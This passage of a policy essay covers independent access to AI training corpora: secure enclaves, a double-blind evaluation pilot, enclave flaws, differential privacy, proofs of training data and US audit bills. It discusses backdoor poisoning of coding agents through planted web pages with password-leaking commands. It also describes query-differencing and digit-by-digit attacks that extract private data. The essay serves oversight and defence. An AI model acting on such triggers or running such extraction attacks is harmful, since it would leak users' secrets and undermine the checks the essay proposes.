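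Hurel and colleagues recommend mostly ordinary security controls: screening the people involved, limiting them to the data their project needs, reviewing their queries for suspicious patterns, and making their passwords expire automatically. They also recommend secure enclaves, the main technical answer to both the privacy and the security objections.

### Inside a secure enclave

Ordinary encryption protects data while it is stored or sent, but a computer has to decrypt the data to work on it. At that point, whoever runs the computer can usually read it. A secure enclave keeps the data encrypted in the machine's memory, so even the operator can't read it.

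The people supplying the data also need to know which program will use it. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer, a process called attestation. Each party releases the decryption key for its data only if the fingerprint matches that of the program it agreed to.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used this approach to address a problem with outside testing. An outside evaluator normally has to show its test questions to the developer, which could then train on them, unless the developer hands over the model's weights. In the pilot, neither the questions nor the weights had to be shared.

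The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an AI auditing non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate evaluation with its own prompts. OpenMined, another non-profit, provided the software. According to its account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the software managed how each side submitted, approved and ran confidential code. MINT Research reports that the model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud, attached to an Intel processor that encrypts its memory.

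The hard part was approving the code, because Google's code for running the model and the evaluator's code for grading it both contained trade secrets, and neither side wanted the other to read everything. The team broke the code into very small pieces and let each side black out the confidential ones. A program automatically checked that the blacked-out pieces called only functions on an approved list, none of which could reach the network. An evaluator could therefore approve code it couldn't read, knowing that the code couldn't send the evaluator's prompts to Google. The enclave ran only after both sides had approved the code.

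Only AVERI could decrypt the results of its run. It graded them and gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The technical report on the pilot gives the computing overhead as under 5%, citing NVIDIA's measurements of the chip. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

According to MINT Research, the report lists three shortcomings. First, some of Google's code was too complicated to rewrite in time, so not all of it could be inspected or held to the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its source code and get an identical copy, although an outside party has validated Google's build process. Third, Google's own services sign and check the attestation report. The evaluators therefore still had to trust Google on several points, although the design was supposed to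 make that unnecessary.

A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute was a real advance, although it used GPT-2, which anyone can download, in place of a frontier model, and its "confidential" test was five rows of a public dataset. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, presents a separate prototype for cases where the developer and the auditor don't trust each other.

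### From test prompts to a corpus

The 2026 pilot protected weights and prompts. Nobody put training data in the enclave, and a corpus would differ in several ways.

An enclave can search a corpus much larger than its memory, because a search program can read the text one piece at a time. Ten trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes, or 500 times the memory of the chip in the pilot. At a gigabyte per second, one machine could read all of it in about 11 hours. A million hours of video, at a gigabyte an hour, would take 25 times as long at the same speed. Running a model is harder, because all its weights have to be in memory to answer a question. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development organised by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, reports that enclaves are typically unsuited to running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several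 terabytes. Data attribution also needs the model's weights, so it has the same limit.

The pilot's approval procedure would be harder to adapt. AVERI knew which prompts it wanted to run and needed one program to run them. A researcher exploring a corpus might start by counting documents about a toxin, notice that many came from one website, and then want to look at that website. If lawyers and engineers had to approve each step, a week's work could take a year. It would be better to agree in advance on a small set of operations, such as counting phrases, drawing random samples and running a classifier, and let the researcher combine them freely.

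The double-blind design could hide a researcher's list of hazardous papers from a developer that might otherwise remove only those papers. This advantage matters more for a corpus than for a benchmark. But the developer also could not tell whether the researcher was looking for toxins or for trade secrets, so the limits on output would have to be strict.

An enclave doesn't set those limits. It shows which program ran, and if the agreed program prints private letters, the enclave will release them.

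### Answers that give too much away

A search tool can reveal a document's contents without displaying the document. Suppose a corpus contains somebody's 16-digit card number after a recognisable phrase. A researcher who can check whether an exact string occurs could search for the phrase followed by each possible first digit, then add each possible second digit, and so on, recovering the whole number in at most 160 searches.

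The usual defence is to refuse to answer when a count is small, say below ten. That would stop this attack if the number appears only once, but a researcher could get round it by comparing two larger counts. Suppose the post-training data includes conversations with 412 users who mention a certain drug. A researcher asks for that total, then for the total excluding women from one village who work as vets. If the second answer is 411, and there is only one such woman, the researcher has learned that she mentioned the drug. Both counts are far above ten, so neither question would be refused. The developer could also limit the number of questions or refuse ones that overlap too much, but it is difficult to predict every combination that would expose someone.

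Differential privacy takes a more reliable approach, which is to add random noise to each answer. The noise has to be large enough that the answer would have been nearly as likely without any one person's data. For every possible set of answers S:

P(answer in S, with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, without her data)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller value of ε ("epsilon") gives stronger protection. If one person can change a count by at most one, adding noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, is enough when the curve's width is 1/ε.

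If ε = 0.5, the noise has a width of 2, and 95% of the time it moves the answer by no more than 6. The researcher might be told 409 or 415 instead of 412, which hardly matters for most research. Any answer is at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely with the vet's data as without it. Somebody who thought there was a 50% chance that she had mentioned the drug could become at most 62% sure.

The protection weakens as the researcher asks more questions. If the tool answered the same question 20 times with fresh noise, the researcher could average the answers and get close to the truth. The epsilons would add up to 10, raising the bound in the guarantee to e^10, or about 22,000. A system therefore needs a limit on the total ε. Keeping 20 questions within a combined ε of 0.5 requires adding 20 times as much noise to each answer, which widens the 95% margin from 6 to 120.

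A web corpus makes this harder because its documents aren't labeled by whom they are about. If one person may appear in up to 50 documents, and the researcher is counting documents, the noise must be 50 times as large. The margin on a single question with ε = 0.5 becomes 300 documents, which is small enough to estimate whether a filter missed ten thousand dangerous documents or a million, but too large to detect 250 poisoned ones. A famous person will appear in far more than 50 documents, and the developer would have to choose a limit without knowing how many documents anyone appears in.

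Hurel and colleagues list differential privacy among the controls against capability reconstruction, but it would do little to prevent reconstruction. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one person or document is in the data while keeping aggregate statistics accurate. A rival wants those statistics, such as the proportions of the data mix and how much of it is code.

Some research can't be done with noisy counts. Someone has to read rollouts to judge whether the developer labelled them correctly, and read a suspicious document to see whether it is poison or just odd. A locked room like the one where OpenAI let opposing lawyers inspect its data would suit this work better. Searches could narrow billions of documents down to a few hundred, and someone could remove names from those before the researcher saw them. If the developer removed the names, the researcher would need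 a way to challenge the edits, since privacy edits can also delete information the research depends on, like the body weights in the diabetes trials.

### Flaws in real enclaves

Enclaves are also less secure in practice than in principle. Meta uses them for WhatsApp's AI features, so that it can summarise people's messages without being able to read them. A security company inspected the system before launch, and Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, published in April 2026, describes 28 problems, eight of them serious. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the technical name for an enclave.)

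Several of the problems made attestation misleading. The system loaded some of its settings after the hardware had taken the software's fingerprint, so an insider at Meta could have used them to run malicious code while the fingerprint still looked correct. The attestation report had no timestamp or one-off code, so an attacker who broke into the enclave once could have saved the report and used it indefinitely to pass off a fake server as the real one. The system also relied on the chip's firmware to report its own security updates, although compromised firmware could report false information.

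Meta fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta had built and deployed the system rather than from the idea of an enclave, but it expects other systems to have similar flaws.

A later finding is harder to blame on one company's mistakes. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. Attestation shows a user that a genuine enclave is running the right software, but not where the enclave is. An attacker can therefore let the user check a legitimate server while sending the user's data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. WhatsApp's system was among those affected.

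These flaws would have different consequences for a corpus. WhatsApp's users need protection from Meta, but a developer already has its own training data. An enclave on the developer's premises would hide only the researcher's side of the work from the developer. If the enclave were broken, the developer could see secret search terms or run a program that always reports no matches. The developer would also have physical access to the machine, and *AViD Workshop 2026* says enclaves usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks.

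Moving the enclave to a neutral data centre would deal with that problem, but a full copy of the corpus would then leave the developer's control. For most safety research, leaving the data where it is and having an outside engineer check the machine is probably better. People whose information is in the corpus would then be about as safe as before, except for what the answers to researchers' queries reveal.

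### Is this the corpus the model was trained on?

Even with a perfect enclave, researchers could be searching a cleaned-up corpus instead of the one the developer used. A cryptographic commitment makes it harder to change the data later. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The developer fingerprints each document, joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair, then repeats until a single fingerprint is left for the whole corpus. Before training starts, the developer gives a regulator this final fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about the data.

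If a researcher wants to confirm that a document was in the committed corpus, the developer only has to supply the document and the fingerprints that were combined with its own, step by step, to produce the overall fingerprint. For 9.7 billion documents, that is 34 fingerprints, or about a kilobyte. The enclave can also recompute the overall fingerprint as it searches the corpus. If the result matches the deposited fingerprint, the search covered every document that the developer committed to.

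But the commitment doesn't show that the developer trained the model on those documents, or that it used no others. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a test for this, called proof-of-training-data. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the order of the data, the training code and regular checkpoints. It also has to fix the run's random numbers in advance, so that it can't pick convenient ones afterwards. A verifier then chooses a few stretches of the run, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next, and checks whether the result is close to the developer's.

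Inspectors can test a developer's account of its training data without retraining the model, which saves compute. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage slightly better than it otherwise would, and the advantage fades as training continues. Each checkpoint should therefore be unusually good at predicting the data that the developer says came just before it. If it isn't, the developer probably used different data.

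These tests are better at catching large substitutions than small ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats ten. The verifier has about a 65% chance of catching at least one altered stretch if the developer swapped the data in 100 of them, but only a 1% chance if the developer added something to a single stretch. The 250 poisoned documents from the backdoor experiments would fit easily into one stretch, and so would the examples needed to plant a secret loyalty. The test that needs less computation can't find them either, because it checks data that the developer has declared.

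Repeating even 1% of a frontier run also takes a lot of computing. For Grok 4, it would take more than four times as much as pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, based on Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training. Even a faithful repeat won't match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow.

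Current work is mostly about checking models after they have been trained. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a lot of progress on proving which model produced a given answer, and its participants thought this was feasible with current methods. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. Such a proof would show that customers are using the model the evaluators tested, but not what it was trained on. Researchers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that somebody did a computation correctly without revealing the data. These used to be many orders of magnitude slower than the computation itself, but the gap has narrowed over the last two years, and some groups hope to prove how much computing a training run used. Others want to measure the electricity a data centre draws, which could help show whether a training run took place but not which documents went into it.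 *AViD Workshop 2026* lists assurance of the training process as a topic for future research.

Until that research succeeds, a researcher could combine less demanding checks. An outsider could add documents containing random numbers before the developer commits to the corpus, then test whether the finished model had memorized them. That could show that the developer trained on at least part of the committed corpus, but not that it used nothing else. Ruling out other data would require records made during the run and people inside the company willing to report false records.

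## Who should get access, and what should the law require?

The main AI safety bills in the US Congress would give auditors or government evaluators access to frontier developers, but none is known to give independent researchers that access. The law could instead leave access voluntary and only protect researchers from lawsuits and bans.

### Researchers who choose their own questions

The best argument for giving vetted researchers access is that they can find problems no standard covers. LAION didn't commission the audit that found child abuse images in its dataset, and nobody would have put "stories about killing fish" on a checklist for Olmo's preference data.

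The main proposal is the independently mediated programme in Harrington and Vermeulen's 2024 study, which the consultancy AWO carried out for Mozilla. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives national regulators much the same role as the mediator, but for platform data.

The US government considered the question in the same year. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received more than 1,400 comments for its *AI Accountability Policy Report*. Some commenters wanted researchers as well as auditors to see inside AI systems, and others warned about trade secrets, privacy and security. The NTIA recommended that agencies require independent audits and inspections of high-risk systems, and that the government invest in tools that give outsiders access. It did not propose a legal right for researchers like the one in Article 40.

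The main weakness of this design is patchy coverage. Researchers study what interests them and what they can get funding for, and nobody has to check the dull parts of a corpus. Vetting has also been very slow under Article 40, though a better procedure could speed it up.

### Licensed and contracted auditors

An auditor must return every year, even when the work holds no research interest, and can see far more than a researcher with one approved project. Giving access to auditors is the most popular design. Brundage and colleagues support it, as do the sponsors of most of the federal bills. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent (letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI 2026).

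Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The best audits today are roughly at this level. At the next level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. The top two levels require auditors to rule out serious deception by the company. For training data, that would mean proving that the corpus an auditor inspected was the one the developer used, which nobody can yet do for a frontier model.

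The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed access rules. It would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a third party every year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization", which would judge whether the framework was good enough and report at least every six months.

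Both kinds of auditor could get access to any records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for their work. The access rules don't mention training data. An auditor who doubted a biosecurity filter could make a good case for seeing what the filter had missed, but the developer could argue that this wasn't reasonably necessary.

The bill also lets developers restrict how auditors work. In the yearly audit, a developer could require auditors to do their review at its offices and ban them from taking notes or making copies. Any restrictions the developer placed on a licensed organisation would have to be narrowly tailored, and the organisation would have to describe any serious limits in its report.

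A university that wanted to use this bill would have to get a licence or work as a subcontractor to a licensed organisation. A subcontractor would take on all the same duties, including confidentiality, and work on the part of the assessment it was given. Other researchers would have the same rights as any member of the public. They could report a safety incident in confidence, and officials could choose whether to review the report.

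The bill's scope is also narrow. It concerns risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It probably wouldn't cover a hidden trigger that made a coding agent leak one customer's passwords, or most privacy problems caused by memorization.

The usual objection to auditors is capture, because the company being checked picks and pays them. The July bill bars auditors and developers from having a financial stake in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. It also requires the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the licensed organisations are independent. An auditor would still want the developer to renew its contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and handle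 their funding, which would deal with the problem more directly.

By early December, Rep. Lori Trahan had revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on verification organisations, sets no binding federal safety standards, and leaves stronger state laws in place. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July version, is not formally attached to the new one.

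Several other measures also rely on auditors:

- U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, and the FRONTIER Act reuses much of its language. Licensed verification organisations would audit developers and assess their safety frameworks. The draft does mention data poisoning, but only in telling the federal AI testing centre, CAISI, to publish tools that help people find and reduce it. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, up from $15 million, and turn state laws including Illinois's SB 315 into federal ones (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026)).
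- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, with verification organisations doing the testing.
- Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

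Illinois is ahead of Congress. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and independent audits under the law begin in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. SB 315 provides for auditors, but there is no sign that it lets researchers apply for data.

Massachusetts might go further and require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed this requirement in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version omits it. The two chambers have until 5 January to agree (Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

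Frontier developers may have outside safety auditors before any of these laws takes effect, because the White House has told them to hire some by 31 December. It is less clear what the auditors will do. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation depend on methods that don't exist yet. There is also no accepted method for auditing a ten-trillion-token corpus.

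### Government evaluators

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

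Government evaluators don't depend on the developer to renew a contract, and they have legal powers that private firms lack. They could also start sooner than a new profession could. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must provide the checks at first because no independent private market for them exists yet, and that it could hand the work to approved private firms as that market develops. However, Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

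An older bill is the clearest about training data. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require the most powerful models to undergo Department of Energy testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill lists the data used to train a system among the materials the department could demand, but only officials would get it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticizes the bill for not making developers disclose anything before training begins, which is when a developer would need to deposit a fingerprint of its corpus.

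Secrecy and political pressure are the main weaknesses of leaving this work to officials. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism that they have revealed very little about how they test frontier models. If officials were the only outsiders who had seen a corpus, the public could not tell whether they had found no problems or had chosen not to report them.

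| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would get access |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; audits from 2028 | Independent auditors |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Licensed verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Verification organisations (and yearly auditors in the July text) |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Verification organisations |
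| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in 2025 | Government evaluators |

### Voluntary access with legal protection

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for researchers, which is different from the safe harbour for developers in copyright suits. Companies would promise not to sue people who tested their models in good faith and followed rules for reporting their findings. They would also either promise not to suspend those people's accounts or let an independent body decide who deserved protection. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also backed a safe harbour for safety research.

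This is the cheapest design and the quickest to set up, because it requires no new agency and no handover of data. It would help with some questions about training data. For example, recovering memorized books from commercial chatbots meant getting past the safeguards in two of them, and a researcher could easily lose their account for doing that.

A safe harbour protects only what a researcher can already do from outside. It would not have given METR's investigators the training records that OpenAI left out of their agreement. Apollo Research's proposed training-run assessments have the same problem, because they need the developer's consent. A safe harbour is therefore worth having alongside any of the other designs, but it can't replace them.

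### A request from start to finish

Suppose a university team notices that the same odd phrase appeared on 3,000 forum pages within two weeks, each time next to a command that sends a user's passwords to an unknown server. The team suspects that someone was trying to plant a backdoor in AI coding agents. It tries the phrase on a frontier model and nothing happens, but the real trigger could be something else on those pages, so the team wants to search the developer's training corpus.

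The table shows what would happen under each design. The designs differ on every choice except illegal material.

| Choice | Vetted researchers | Auditors | Government evaluators | Voluntary access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | A public authority approves the team | The team needs a licence or a subcontract | The team can only send officials a tip | The developer decides |
| Scope | The team's question, if it needs the data | Whatever the audit standard covers | Whatever officials choose to check | Whatever the developer agrees to |
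| Place | The developer's machines, on the authority's terms | Often the developer's offices, under its security rules | Inside the company | Wherever the developer chooses |
| Who pays | The developer pays for the search, and a grant covers the team | The developer | Taxpayers, or a levy on developers | Negotiable |
| Publication | The authority settles disputes over cuts | The developer publishes a redacted report | Officials decide | The contract decides |
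| Illegal material | Stop, preserve and report | Same | Same | Same |
| Refusal | An order, then fines | Fines | Fines, or a block on release | No remedy |

A law that gave vetted researchers access could handle the request as follows.

A research team should qualify if it belongs to a university or non-profit research group, discloses its funding, and has no members who work for a rival developer. Members would also agree not to join one for a year. The authority should approve each institution's security and legal arrangements once, rather than for every project. This would have spared the Dutch team some of the paperwork that caused its application for TikTok data to fail. Researchers without an institution could apply through an approved one.

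The team should get searches for the phrase, the command and the server's address, plus a looser search for reworded versions, but it doesn't need to browse the corpus. The searches should cover one named model's training data and the raw web pages from which the developer selected it. For each match, the developer would report the web address, the collection date, and whether filtering removed the page. The team could look for the same pages in Common Crawl, but only the developer knows which ones it trained on.

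The answer could well be reassuring. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% success rate for planted comments. At that rate, only about four of the 3,000 pages would reach the final corpus, far fewer than even a simple backdoor has needed in experiments so far. If the search found 400 pages there, somebody should test the model much more thoroughly.

The developer should run the search on its own machines, with an engineer from the authority watching. The team would then read a sample of the matches, say 200, on a locked computer, with personal details removed. A secure enclave could hide the search terms from the developer, but it probably isn't worth the trouble here, because the developer is the likely victim of this attack and has good reason to want the pages found.

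The authority should still test the search. It could pick 50 documents at random from the corpus the developer fingerprinted before training, and check that the search finds a distinctive phrase from each. If the search found all 50, the authority could be 95% confident that it would find at least 94% of such documents. This test would catch a faulty search, but not a developer that had left documents out of the fingerprinted corpus.

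The developer should pay for the computing and for its engineers' time. Computing is the smallest expense. Indexing ten trillion tokens by Barmina and colleagues' method would take roughly 100,000 to 117,000 hours of processor time, or about $10,000 to $12,000 at an assumed ten cents an hour. The engineers' time would probably cost more. The authority could charge frontier developers a yearly fee, much as the July FRONTIER Act would to fund its register of large developers. The team's salaries should come from a research grant, so that no researcher depends on the company's money.

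**Publication review.** The team should write its own report and send it to the developer, which would have 30 days to propose cuts and give a reason for each. The authority would decide any dispute. Under the July FRONTIER Act, only federal officials or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of an excessive redaction. The team should be able to ask for one itself.

Some redactions would be reasonable. If the phrase works, anyone who reads it could attack the model's users, so the team should withhold it until the developer has a fix, for up to 90 days. The team could still publish the number of matches, their dates, and the kinds of website they came from. It should also publish the result when it finds no matches, or outsiders would hear only about the alarming searches.

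**Illegal material.** If a matched page links to images of child sexual abuse, the team should stop reading and make no copy. The developer would preserve the record, and the authority would pass it to the police or whichever body handles such reports. Stolen passwords should be handled the same way, so that someone can warn their owners. The team should be free to say that it found pirated books, but authors would have to get their evidence from the developer.

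The planted pages may be evidence of a crime. It is unclear whether the developer would have to report them under the July FRONTIER Act, which counts "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights as a safety incident. Poisoned data changes the weights without the attacker having access to them, and lawyers could argue over whether that counts as a safety incident, so a law on training data should name poisoning explicitly.

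The developer might object that the collection dates would reveal how its web crawler works. It should then have to offer an alternative, such as the month instead of the exact date, and the authority should rule within 15 days. If the developer still refused, the authority could order the search and fine the developer for each day of delay.

The July FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year of refusal. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is about 0.7% of revenue, while the EU AI Act's 3% maximum would be $1.5 billion. A developer with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the smaller fine, so the authority should also be able to send in its own engineers to run the search. The team should be able to go to court if the authority does nothing.

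Access depends on the developer still having the data. The July FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to keep verification organisations' reports and supporting materials for five years, but that wouldn't cover a corpus that no auditor had asked to see. The law would need to require developers to keep the corpus, the rejected pages and the collection records for as long as they offer the model, and for some years afterwards.
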